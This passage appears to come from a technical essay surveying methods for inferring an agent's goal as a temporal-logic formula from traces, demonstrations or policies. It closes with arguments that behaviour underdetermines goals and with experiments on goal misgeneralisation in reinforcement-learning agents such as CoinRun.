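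Nobody knows the minimum formula size for many of these tasks, so the ratio of 1.01 doesn't mean that Bolt comes within 1 per cent of it. The scores also don't show how often Bolt recovered the known formulae that the benchmark programs used to generate the traces, because any formula that separates the traces counts as a solution. Raha and colleagues warn that a formula much smaller than the original can often separate randomly drawn traces.

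Their own robot example shows how easily this happens. The formula F (o ∧ F X c) ∧ G ¬w has size 10, but X X X X o, "the robot is in the office at the fifth step", separates the same four runs with size 5. The shorter formula leaves out the container and the wet area, and it works only because of when the robot happened to be in the office in these runs.

### Noisy traces and planning agents

An exact method must fit every label, including wrong ones. If one trace is mislabelled, the formula will get longer to fit it, or no formula will fit. MaxSAT solvers avoid this by giving some constraints a weight and minimising the total weight of the violated ones. The formula can then contradict a few of the labels.

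Tolerating errors also makes formulae shorter. In one set of tests in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021), raising the permitted share of errors from 0.1 to 10 per cent reduced the average formula size from 3.47 to 2.59 and the average running time from 357 to 212 seconds. But a formula that treats rare runs as noise can omit a condition that matters only in those runs. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) extends the MaxSAT approach to cases where the observer isn't sure what happened in a run, by considering several possible versions of it.

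*Learning Interpretable Behaviour Classifiers for PDDL Planning* (Lequen, 2024) uses MaxSAT to find temporal formulae that describe the behaviour of planning agents. The formulae can contain "for every" and "there is", as in "every child is eventually served", so they still make sense in a new problem with different children. The program first fixes the formula's shape and the kinds of object it refers to, and the solver then fills in the operators and basic facts. Traces of the agent being described have positive weights and traces of other agents have negative ones, and the solver looks for a formula that maximises the total weight of the traces that satisfy it.

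In one of the test problems, an agent makes sandwiches in a kitchen, puts them on trays and serves them to children. Lequen wrote three agents for it, one of which serves each sandwich as soon as it is ready. For this agent, the program found a formula meaning that some tray leaves the kitchen and later comes back. The formula classified every test run correctly but missed a training run with two children and two trays, in which no tray had to come back. An exact method would have rejected the formula because of that run.

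The program also requires that at least one run of the agent satisfy the formula and at least one run of another agent violate it. Otherwise the solver could return a formula that is true of every run. But this requirement also rules out "every child is eventually served", a goal that all three agents share and achieve. The formula therefore describes how the agent differs from the others.

The method works only for small formulae. With two operators and one quantifier ("for every" or "there is"), it took about four seconds per formula. With three operators and two quantifiers it took about 50 seconds, and with four operators and two quantifiers it reached the 24-hour limit. In a problem about picking up spanners to tighten nuts, it perfectly described an agent that takes every spanner, but found no complete description of one that takes exactly as many as it needs.

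### Without unwanted traces

If the sample contains only wanted traces, the formula "true" fits all of them, however many there are. It has size 1 and no formula is shorter, so searching for the shortest formula reveals nothing about the goal.

This is a practical problem for anyone studying a policy, because watching a policy shows only what it does. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, make up for the missing unwanted traces by preferring strict formulae. One formula is stricter than another if it is true of only some of the traces that satisfy the other. The user sets a maximum size, and the program looks for a formula within that limit that is true of all the observed traces, where no stricter formula also meets both conditions. Without the limit, the strictest formula would be a list of the observed traces.

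Even so, there can be more than one answer. For the traces {a}{b} and {c}{a}{b} and a maximum formula size of 3, the candidates include X F b, G F b and c U a. Each is true of some traces that violate the other two, so none is stricter than another. Roy and colleagues return one of the strictest formulae and leave finding all of them to future work. They also note that a result E. Mark Gold established in 1967 implies that no method can be sure of eventually identifying every LTL formula from wanted traces alone.

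The alternative is to get unwanted traces from another source, but the formula then depends on that source. Roy and colleagues cite work by Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz that compares demonstrations with random runs. In the sandwich problem, random runs would rarely serve every child, so "every child is eventually served" could separate them from the agent's runs. If the other runs come from competent agents, as in Lequen's tests, the same formula doesn't distinguish them from the agent's runs.

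### How hard the search is

Mascle and colleagues study which operators make it hard to find the shortest formula, leaving out negation and U. For a fixed set of propositions, exactly one of which is true at each step, the problem is NP-complete if the grammar contains any of these pairs:

- X and "and"
- X and "or"
- F and "and"
- G and "or"

Otherwise, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the shortest formula. A goal like "a, then b" needs F and "and", so it is in the hard group. Two or three propositions are enough to make the problem hard.

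When the number of propositions can grow with the sample, finding the shortest formula is also hard with only F and "or". The proof uses the hitting set problem, which is to choose as few elements as possible so that every set in a given list contains at least one of them. Each set becomes a wanted trace in which the propositions for its elements appear, with a filler proposition at the remaining steps. The single unwanted trace contains only the filler. If elements 2 and 5 are enough, then F (a₂ ∨ a₅) separates the traces. If the smallest choice has k elements, it gives a formula of size 2k, and Mascle and colleagues prove that no other kind of formula is shorter. A fast way to find the shortest formula would therefore solve the hitting set problem quickly.

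Finding a nearly shortest formula can also be hard. If formulae are built from F and "and" and the number of propositions can grow, then unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a formula within a factor of (1 − ε) ln n of the shortest, where n is the number of wanted traces. If formulae use only X and "and", a fast method always finds one within a factor of three of the shortest.

*The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024) adds U and considers infinite traces that end in a loop. The problem is NP-complete if the formula can contain any number of operators that join two parts, such as "and", "or" and U. If the user fixes a maximum number of these operators, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many times X, F and G appear. For example, F (a ∧ F b) has only one such operator. As with Boolean formulae, the hardest cases therefore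 mostly involve formulae that a person would struggle to read.

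## The case for inferring the goal from behaviour

A method that fits a formula to labelled traces uses only what happened in each run. But the options the agent passed up are also evidence about its goal. A long detour around a puddle is better evidence that a robot is trying to stay dry than a run that never came near water, although both traces satisfy G ¬puddle. Researchers who think that behaviour can reveal the goal therefore look for the formula whose pursuit best predicts what the policy does, given how the environment works.

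Inferring the goal from behaviour requires no access to the policy's internals, so it also works for agents that don't store separate values for each goal. We can test the inferred goal by fitting a formula to behaviour in some situations and checking its predictions in others.

### Scoring formulae against random actions

Suppose a robot gives n demonstrations, which are runs in which it tries to do its task. For a candidate formula, let p be the share of the demonstrations that satisfy it, and q the probability that a run of random actions would satisfy it. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, assume that the robot succeeds with probability p and is otherwise as random as possible. Under this assumption, the probability of a demonstration is the probability of producing it by random actions, multiplied by p/q if it satisfies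 the formula and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. Multiplying over all the demonstrations and taking the logarithm gives the formula's score:

n [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The score measures how much better the formula accounts for the demonstrations than random action does. Here are four cases with five demonstrations:

| Demonstrations that satisfy the formula | Random runs that satisfy it | Likelihood compared with random actions |
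|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | the same |
| 5 of 5 | 50% | 32 times higher |
| 5 of 5 | 1% | 10 billion times higher |
| 4 of 5 | 1% | 8.3 million times higher |

The formula in the first row, "true", fits every run and scores zero. In the last row, a demanding formula that the robot fails once in five attempts scores much higher than an undemanding one that it always satisfies, which shows that the method tolerates failures. A formula and its negation would get equal scores, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also require p to be at least q, so that the robot does no worse than chance.

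Random behaviour takes the place of the missing unwanted traces. It also helps to choose between some formulas that strictness alone can't rank. For example, X F b, G F b and c U a all fit the traces {a}{b} and {c}{a}{b}, and none is stricter than the others, so the one that random actions satisfy least often is chosen.

This score does not depend on the formula's length. If the same demonstrations satisfy two formulae and one implies the other, the stricter one scores at least as high. As before, only limiting the candidate formulae rules out one that just lists the demonstrations.

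Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the method in a grid with lava, water, drying tiles and recharge tiles. The robot already had the formula for "recharge and avoid lava", and a person gave five demonstrations to teach it one more requirement. From 930 candidates, the program picked the right one, which was that after stepping in water, the robot must visit a drying tile before recharging. The program used implications between candidates to skip most of them, so it computed q for only 172 and finished in about 95 seconds. This was a single test, and two of the three parts of the goal were given in advance.

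### Goals that the agent fails to achieve

The 2017 model goes wrong when actions have uncertain outcomes, because it treats luck as something the agent can choose. An agent that could choose its luck would never slip, so the model doesn't expect it to correct its course after slipping. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, fix this by working out, for each candidate formula, how an agent pursuing it would act at every step. The calculation starts at the end of the run and works backwards:

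- A finished run has the value θ if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't.
- The value Q of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes.
- The value V of a decision point is ln Σ e^Q, summed over the available actions.
- The agent takes an action with probability e^(Q − V).

Suppose one move remains and θ is 5. An action that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has Q = 4.5, and one that succeeds half the time has Q = 2.5. The agent takes the better action with probability 0.88. At θ = 0 it acts at random, and as θ grows it gets closer to optimal. The program adjusts θ until the modelled agent succeeds as often as the real one.

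The naive way to do this requires a tree of every possible run. With four actions, two outcomes for each and ten steps, the tree has 8¹⁰ branches, more than a billion. Merging the parts of the tree that are equivalent under the formula reduces it to a few hundred or a few thousand nodes.

The resulting model can infer a goal from a run that fails to achieve it. In one example, an agent heads for a yellow tile while avoiding red ones, but a downward wind pushes it off course and it never arrives. Under the new model, this run is more than three times as likely given the goal "reach yellow and avoid red" as given either half of that goal or random action. The older model ranks the full goal last of the three formulae, and all three below random action. A program that fits formulae to traces has no good way to use such a run, because labelling it as wanted rules out the true goal, and we can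 only label it as unwanted if we already know that the agent failed.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia also scored eight candidates on six demonstrations of the lava and water task, including one failed demonstration. The scores are log-likelihoods relative to random action, so the demonstrations are about 2.7 times as likely under a candidate that scores one point higher.

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
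| Recharge, avoid lava, don't recharge while wet | 27 |
| Recharge, don't recharge while wet | 15 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Recharge, avoid lava | 4 |
| True (random action) | 0 |
| Avoid lava, don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |

The real task ranks first, and makes the demonstrations about 160,000 times as likely as the runner-up does. "Avoid lava" is part of that task but scores far below zero on its own, probably because an agent that only had to avoid lava would stay well away from it, while the demonstrated routes pass close by. Adding it to "recharge" lowers the score slightly, but adding it to "recharge, don't recharge while wet" raises the score by 12. So we can't find the goal by scoring its parts separately and combining the best ones.

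These eight candidates are just the combinations of the three true requirements. The test shows that scoring can identify the right formula, but not that a search would find it among thousands of wrong ones. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave open which formulae to score and how plausible to consider each one before seeing any demonstrations.

### What a longer formula costs

One answer to both questions came two years later. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, choose the task φ that minimises

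−ln Pr(demonstrations | φ) + size(φ),

where size is the length of the task's description in a fixed code. The first term is the surprise, which is large if an agent pursuing φ would be unlikely to behave as the demonstrator did. Each extra unit of length has to make the demonstrations at least 2.7 times as likely to pay for itself. By this rule, the lava requirement in the table is worth including as long as it adds fewer than 12 units to the description.

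The surprise grows with the number of demonstrations, but the penalty for length stays the same. With a hundred similar demonstrations instead of six, the lava requirement would lower the surprise by about 200 rather than 12. Simplicity therefore matters most when there are few demonstrations. It also matters when tasks predict exactly the same behaviour, because the choice between them then depends entirely on the code, however many demonstrations there are.

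Their search generates its own labelled traces. Suppose an agent slips into water, goes out of its way to a drying tile and then heads for the recharge tile. The detour is surprising if the task is only to recharge, but less so if going straight to the recharge tile would have counted as a failure. The program adds the direct route to its list of unwanted runs, looks for a small task that fits the list, and checks what is still surprising. In their experiments, where tasks were represented as automata instead of LTL formulae, one or two demonstrations were enough to identify a task.

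Similar reasoning works for the G part of a goal. If an agent could have earned more reward by crossing an area and didn't, the area was probably off limits. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) ranks possible constraints by how likely each one makes the demonstrations.

### Training a policy for every candidate

These methods start from recorded runs. Someone who has the policy itself can also find out what it would do in states it has never visited and how strongly it prefers one action to another. Yuasa and colleagues, who train a new policy for each candidate formula, use both.

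#### How the search works

In a candidate F(…) ∧ G(…), each bracket holds either an AND of ORs or an OR of ANDs, with at most two clauses. A string of 3N + 2 bits encodes a candidate with N propositions. Three bits for each proposition record whether it is negated, whether it belongs under F or G, and which clause it is in. Each of the last two bits gives the form of one bracket.

In the car-parking environment, the propositions are g (the car is at its goal), o (it is near the other car) and w (it is near a wall). The formula F g ∧ G(¬o ∧ ¬w) has the code 011 011 001 00. Flipping the last bit turns it into F g ∧ G(¬o ∨ ¬w), which allows the car to be near the other car or a wall, but not both at once.

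The search starts from a random string and scores its neighbours, the strings that differ from it in one bit. It moves to the best neighbour and repeats. When no neighbour is better, it also tries changing the form of both brackets in each neighbour, then explores around the three best neighbours before stopping. The program runs several searches from different starting points to reduce the risk of getting stuck, and returns the best formula found.

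To score a candidate, the program turns the formula into an automaton and rewards an agent for progress through it. It discards candidates whose policies earn almost no reward, since these are usually impossible to satisfy. Many different policies can be optimal for the same formula, so in two of the three environments it trains three and keeps the one whose choices are most spread out. It then compares the policies' action probabilities in a sample of states, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

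D(s) = Σ π_candidate(a|s) ln [π_candidate(a|s) / π_target(a|s)], summed over the actions a

Suppose the target policy takes one of four actions 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent. A candidate policy that takes the same action 94 per cent of the time and each of the others 2 per cent has a divergence of 0.01. A policy that chooses evenly among the four has a divergence of 2.1.

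This comparison rules out what Yuasa and colleagues call catch-all explanations. If we instead counted how many of the target's runs satisfy each formula, "eventually reach the goal, or the other car, or a wall" would get a perfect score for nearly any driver. But an agent trained on that formula has no reason to prefer the goal to a wall, so its actions won't match those of a policy that always drives to the goal.

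The final score is a weighted average of the divergences, with more weight on states where the target policy is more certain and zero weight on states where it has no preference. This weighting ignores some evidence. If the target policy is indifferent between two routes, a formula that strongly favours one of them is not penalised for the mismatch.

#### What the searches found

Yuasa and colleagues trained a target policy on a known formula in each of three environments. The first, capture the flag, is a grid game with four propositions about the agents, flags and territory. The blue agent has to reach the red flag while the red agent isn't at the blue flag, and either avoid the red agent or stay in blue territory. In the second, a car has to reach its parking space without coming too close to the walls or another car. In the third, a simulated robot has to reach a goal without entering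 a hazard or touching a vase.

| Environment | Candidates | Searches | Found the known formula | Candidates tried per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | 640 | 10 | 2 | 7–11% |
| Car parking | 96 | 8 | 3 | 27–45% |
| Robot navigation | 96 | 8 | 6 | 22–30% |

Yuasa and colleagues report eight successes for the robot in their text, but their table shows six. Of the 26 single searches, 15 failed. But the known formula had the lowest divergence in all three environments, so the full procedure returned it each time. For parking, they also tried leaving out the weights or either of the steps for escaping dead ends, and none of these versions found the formula.

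The second-best formulas are less reassuring. In capture the flag, the second-best formula's divergence is only 1.8 times that of the correct one, and its F part merely requires the blue agent to leave its own territory. For parking, the second-best formula is F o ∧ G(¬g ∨ ¬w), which makes an encounter with the other car the objective. Yuasa and colleagues suggest that it captures the runs in which the car crashes, but it may just be where two searches got stuck.

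The hardest test used a robot that no LTL formula had trained. Its reward depended on its distance from the goal and on reaching the goal or a hazard, and it reached the goal about 60 per cent of the time. The best three formulae were almost tied:

| Formula | Divergence (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| F(goal ∨ ¬vase) ∧ G ¬hazard | 3.0501 |
| F ¬goal ∧ G(¬hazard ∨ ¬vase) | 3.0504 |
| F(goal ∨ hazard) ∧ G ¬vase | 3.0508 |

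Yuasa and colleagues call the first formula reasonable, since the robot does avoid hazards and sometimes hits the vase. But its F part is true as soon as the robot is anywhere other than at the vase, so it doesn't require the robot to go to the goal. The formula mentions the vase because every candidate has to use every proposition. The second formula permits hazards as long as there is no vase in them, and its divergence is only 0.01 per cent higher. With one training run per candidate, a gap that small could easily be chance.

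Most policies that need explaining resemble this robot more than the others. When the target and the candidates are trained the same way, the right formula can match almost perfectly, and its divergence was 0.00 in both parking and navigation. If the target was trained differently, part of the divergence comes from the difference in training rather than in goals.

#### The cost

In capture the flag, the two successful searches tried about 52 and 65 candidates, which took roughly 350 training runs at three policies per candidate. All ten searches took almost 1,600 runs, unless the program reuses results. The eight parking searches tried 257 candidates in total, although only 96 exist. Without reuse, training policies for all 96 would have taken fewer runs and could not have missed the best candidate. Local search becomes worthwhile with more propositions, but the number of candidates grows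 exponentially, and each one still needs its own training. Yuasa and colleagues list the amount of training among the method's limitations, along with the assumption that the target policy is close to optimal.

### Comparing desirable and undesirable policies

Another method avoids retraining but needs a set of policies to compare. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, look for a short formula that separates desirable policies from undesirable ones. Their formulae put a threshold on a probability. For example, P>0.9 [F(a ∧ F b)] means the policy achieves "a, then b" with a probability above 0.9.

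Combining a policy with a model of its environment leaves only probabilities and no open choices. The tool, PriTL, can therefore calculate how likely each policy is to satisfy a formula without collecting any runs. It tries LTL formulae in order of length, starting with the shortest. For each one, it finds the lowest probability among the desirable policies and the highest among the undesirable ones. If the first exceeds the second by more than 0.05, PriTL returns the formula with a threshold halfway between them. If no single formula works, it tries joining formulae with "and" and "or".

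The tests used a version of FrozenLake in which the agent often slips sideways. The grid has two campsites, labelled a and b, and several holes, labelled h.

| Task of the desirable policies | Tasks of the undesirable policies | Formula found |
|---|---|---|
| F a ∧ G ¬h | F a | P>0.76 [G ¬h] |
| F a ∧ G ¬h | F a; G ¬h | P>0.76 [¬h U a] |
| F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬h | F a ∧ G ¬h; F b ∧ G ¬h | P>0.5 [F a] ∧ P>0.99 [F b] |

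Each search in this test took between 2 and 24 seconds. The desirable policies in the first two rows have the same task, but the formulae differ because the undesirable policies differ. In the first row, all the policies reach the campsite, so the formula includes only the holes. The second row adds undesirable policies that avoid the holes without going to the campsite, so its formula also includes the campsite.

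So the formula describes what distinguishes the desirable policies, as with the sandwich-making agents. It can also miss part of the task. In a test that compared good and poor policies for "a, then b", PriTL found only "b" from ten policies. With more policies it found "a and b", but never the order, presumably because policies that reached both campsites tended to do so in the right order.

### Asking the agent questions

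All the methods so far work from behaviour that the agent happens to show. In *Explaining AI Decisions Using Efficient Methods for Learning Sparse Boolean Formulae*, Jha, Sahai and colleagues (2018) instead choose the situations themselves. They treat a program as an oracle that they can run on any input, and ask which facts about the input lead to a particular decision.

Suppose there are five propositions, a to e, and the decision is "yes" exactly when a ∨ b is true. The procedure starts with two inputs that get different answers, such as {a, c} (yes) and {d, e} (no). They differ in a, c, d and e. It then tests an input halfway between them, {a, c, d, e}. The answer is yes, so this input replaces {a, c}, and the pair now differs only in a and c. The next test, {a, d, e}, also gives yes. Now the two inputs differ only in a, so a must affect the decision. Fixing a as false and repeating the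 procedure finds b.

Each question in the search for a relevant proposition rules out about half the remaining candidates, so doubling the number of propositions adds only about one question for each relevant one. But the number of questions grows exponentially with the number of relevant propositions, so the method suits decisions that depend on a few facts. Once the program has the relevant propositions, it looks for two formulae that fit all the answers so far but disagree on some input, and asks about that input. It stops when all the remaining formulae are logically equivalent.

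In one test, a route planner had to cross a 50 × 50 grid with 177 obstacle cells, and the method had to explain why the planner's path avoided a certain group of cells. There are 2¹⁷⁷ ways to place or remove the obstacles, which is too many to try. The method ran the planner on 48 different maps in about two minutes and found that the path avoided the group because two particular cells contained obstacles.

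The answer explains a decision and doesn't state the planner's goal, which was to find the shortest path. But choosing inputs on which two explanations disagree would be just as useful for inferring goals. In ChessWorld, for example, removing the black queen would distinguish a king pursuing "pawn ∧ bishop" from one pursuing "queen ∧ pawn ∧ bishop". None of the goal searches described above changes the environment in this way. Yuasa and colleagues sample many states, but always with the same rules and layout.

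### A goal or a summary of actions

Many methods for explaining policies don't look for a goal. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and finds many methods that build a readable copy of the policy, most often a decision tree. Such a copy shows which action the agent takes in each kind of state, but the reader still has to guess why.

In *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021) turn a policy into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, take this action". In their example, an agent on a 20 × 20 grid has to reach the top right corner and avoid mud near the centre. In most cells, going up and going right are equally good. An ordinary rule learner has to reproduce an arbitrary choice between them, which takes many rules. Coppens and colleagues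 let the learner use either action wherever the policy does not clearly favour one, which makes the rules fewer and simpler.

These rules and the formula "F corner ∧ G ¬mud" can fit the same policy equally well. The rules are easier to check, because we only have to compare actions state by state. The formula is shorter, but to predict an action from it we also need to know the map and work out a route. However, we can use it to predict actions on maps the agent has never seen.

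Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues learned a numerical reward from demonstrations of "recharge and avoid lava", and an agent that maximised it behaved correctly. When they removed one recharge tile, an agent maximising the same reward crossed the lava to reach another. The Boolean formula forbids lava on either map. That is a good reason to write a robot's instructions as a formula, but it doesn't show whether a policy that somebody else has trained will follow the formula on a new map.

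For the muddy grid, we could find out by moving the target to the bottom left corner and showing the agent its new position. The goal formula predicts that the agent will turn round, while rules such as "go up or right" predict that it will keep walking to the old corner. If it keeps going there, the rules were the better description, even though the formula fitted every run on the original map.

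## The case that behaviour does not settle the goal

If the agent in the muddy grid turns round when its target moves, it is not following the rule "go up or right", but several goal formulae may predict the same turn. Sceptics argue that watching an agent rarely narrows its possible goals down to one. They rely partly on theorems about numerical rewards, which support their case less strongly when the goal has to be a Boolean set. The rest of their evidence comes from experiments on trained agents and is harder to answer.

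### One policy, many rewards

In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that depend only on the state the agent arrives in. If R lists these rewards, the policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

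(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_π and P_a give the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the policy, so the inequality means that in every state, the policy's action leads to an expected next-state value at least as high as a does. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it, because every action is then equally good. Usually infinitely many other rewards satisfy it too.

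An agent in a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5, can step left, step right or stay. Its policy is to step right until it reaches square 5 and then stay there. If rewards can be any numbers, a reward of 1 on square 5 fits the policy, and so does that reward plus 0.5 on square 4. A Boolean goal gives each square either 1 or 0, so there are 32 candidates. Six sets of rewarded squares fit: the empty set, {5}, {4, 5}, {3, 4, 5}, {2, 3, 4, 5} and the whole corridor. A set like {3, 5} doesn't fit, because an agent on square 3 would do better to stay there.

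Skalse and colleagues consider a policy that takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so any action it never takes must be suboptimal. If the goal were {4, 5}, such an agent would sometimes stay on square 4. Ours never does, which rules out {4, 5}, and similar reasoning rules out every other Boolean set except {5}. The numerical ambiguity remains, because the extra 0.5 on square 4 still fits the agent's behaviour.

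They also analyse agents that make mistakes according to a known rule, choosing better actions more often than worse ones. In a deterministic environment, such an agent's policy determines the reward for every possible move up to potential shaping. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.

Shaping can change a numerical reward without changing which policies are optimal, but on a chessboard it can't turn one goal set into another, except by swapping "every square" and "no square". Suppose the king earns 1 for each step that ends on a goal square and 0 for any other step. The reward for landing on a square then doesn't depend on where the king came from. For that to remain true after shaping, Φ must be equal on all the squares from which the king can get there, which are the square itself, since the king may stay, and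 its neighbours. Φ is therefore constant across the board, and shaping adds the same amount to every reward. This can produce a different goal set only if the original rewards are all 0 or all 1.

So if the agent is optimal in this sense, or errs in a known way, its complete policy can reveal a Boolean goal set almost entirely, but a few recorded runs reveal much less. If the corridor agent starts on square 4 and steps to square 5, square 1 could also be a goal that was too far away. Skalse and colleagues show that rewards in unvisited states can vary widely, as long as they don't make it worthwhile to leave the observed path.

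Temporal formulae bring some of the ambiguity back. If a vault has only one door, any run that starts outside satisfies F vault exactly when it satisfies F (door ∧ F vault), so even the complete policy can't show whether the agent cares about the door.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that a reward inferred under one set of rules can be almost arbitrary wherever the rules change. Their proof requires rewards that can differ for every combination of state, action and next state. A formula about squares can't vary this way, because it gives a square the same value however the agent arrived. But it still has don't-cares, which become a problem when a change to the board makes new assignments possible.

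### Goals and planning errors

Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption that the observer knows how the agent plans. They define a planner as any function that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function are compatible with an observed policy if the planner turns that reward function into that policy. Every reward function is compatible with every policy, since we can choose a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the policy.

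Suppose a king goes to a square that the queen and the pawn share, but always avoids the knight's squares, even when this takes longer. It may be pursuing ¬knight U (queen ∧ pawn) efficiently. Or it may be pursuing F (queen ∧ pawn) with a planner that never considers routes through knight squares. The king would make the same moves on every board in either case, so testing it on more boards would not show which goal it has.

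One might hope that the simpler account is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the reward. Given any compatible pair, a short extra piece of code can run the planner to obtain the policy, and a little more can turn the policy into any of these pairs:

- a planner that always outputs this policy, and a reward of zero everywhere
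- a planner that takes the largest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does
- a planner that takes the smallest immediate reward, and the negative of that reward

Each of these is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair, but none is what anyone means by the agent's goal.

A similar argument applies to any sensible pair of planner and reward. Reversing both adds very little code and leaves the policy unchanged. Under this reading, the agent wants the opposite of what it seems to want and consistently acts against that goal. All this assumes a programming language in which basic operations such as negation are short.

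Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account of a human is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. They point out, for example, that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and that cultures disagree about which decisions are rational. This evidence applies poorly to a chess king, which may simply move to the nearest goal square. In that case the sensible account is short too, but simplicity still doesn't favour it over the degenerate ones by any useful margin.

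Requiring the goal to be a Boolean formula over fixed propositions rules out the second and third degenerate pairs in the list, because a formula about squares can't express "do whatever the policy does". The first pair remains, as the formula "false" with a planner that contains the entire policy. A search that counted only the length of the formula and allowed any planner could return "false" for every agent.

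A goal and its negation can also produce the same behaviour. A king that skilfully pursues "queen ∧ pawn" behaves exactly like one whose goal is "¬(queen ∧ pawn)", which differs by a single symbol, but who always chooses the worst move for achieving it.

To choose between such accounts, we need an assumption about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption, because observation alone can't supply it. The method that scores formulae against random actions already makes one, since it requires the robot to satisfy its formula at least as often as random actions would. This seems reasonable for a trained program, because training selects for success, and a policy that reliably worked against its own goal would be very odd. But training gives no reason to prefer one account of the king that avoids the knight, since it could produce an aversion to knight squares as easily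 as a blind spot.

We can predict this king without knowing which account is right, but someone who wants to build a better planner for the same goal needs to know, because under F (queen ∧ pawn) that planner would walk straight across the knight's squares.

### The coin at the end of the level

Trained agents can also learn a different goal from the one their designers rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They use "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

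Their best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the formulae "F coin" and "F end" were true of the same runs. Because the formulae are also equally long, neither more training data nor a preference for short formulae could separate them.

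Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

Success rates can hide this. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin often lies on the way. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. When the coin wasn't in its path, the trained agent moved past it.

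#### The wall and the critic

Besides "F coin" and "F end", the agent's goal might have been to reach a wall, because the coin had always been beside one. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the end wall. An agent with that goal should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. "Move right" describes this agent better than any of the three places does, but no set of squares can express it because it is a direction.

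The same test counts against readouts based on learned values. The agent has a trained actor, which chooses actions, and a trained critic, which estimates values and guides the actor's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference in 950 images. A readout of the critic would therefore have been "F wall", but the actor ran through the wall every time. The argument that a readout of values is faithful assumes that the agent chooses its actions by comparing those values, which this agent does not do.

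#### Other games

Adding some variety to training can change the outcome. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, Shah and colleagues report in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues always put the reward in a maze, a piece of cheese, near the upper right corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until they made that region quite large.

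In another maze the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The formulae "yellow", "line" and "yellow ∧ line" all fit the training equally well. Langosco and colleagues then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases. This favours "yellow" over "line". It is weaker evidence against "yellow ∧ line", which is true of neither object and so predicts no preference between them.

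### Which goal does training produce?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains how a wrong goal can survive training. In its example, a mouse in a maze should go to the cheese. The cheese is usually in the corner, so the proxy goal "go to the corner" mostly produces the same behaviour. The paper calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can do as well as possible on the proxy goal and still do badly on the true one.

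Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, only 1 per cent of the training levels are distinguishing, and training stops once the average score is within 0.01 of the best possible. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may well stop there. If 90 per cent of the levels it meets later are distinguishing, and ignoring the cheese can lower its score by more than 0.8 in each, its average score can be more than 0.72 below the best possible.

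They propose training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese then keeps meeting mazes with the cheese somewhere else. They prove that an agent whose worst shortfall is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of optimal on any mixture of the available levels. The proof assumes that the designers can generate levels that distinguish the goals and can reward the agent correctly in them. In their experiments, agents trained with practical versions of this method misgeneralised less often than agents given standard training, but still sometimes did.

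This makes the designer's formula a better guide to behaviour on those levels, but it doesn't help us choose between two formulae that imply the same behaviour on every available level.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, study what agents do when training leaves the goal open. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents learned a single target, such as a red cross, and the other 96 learned one target and then another. They then ran each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes the agent had never seen.

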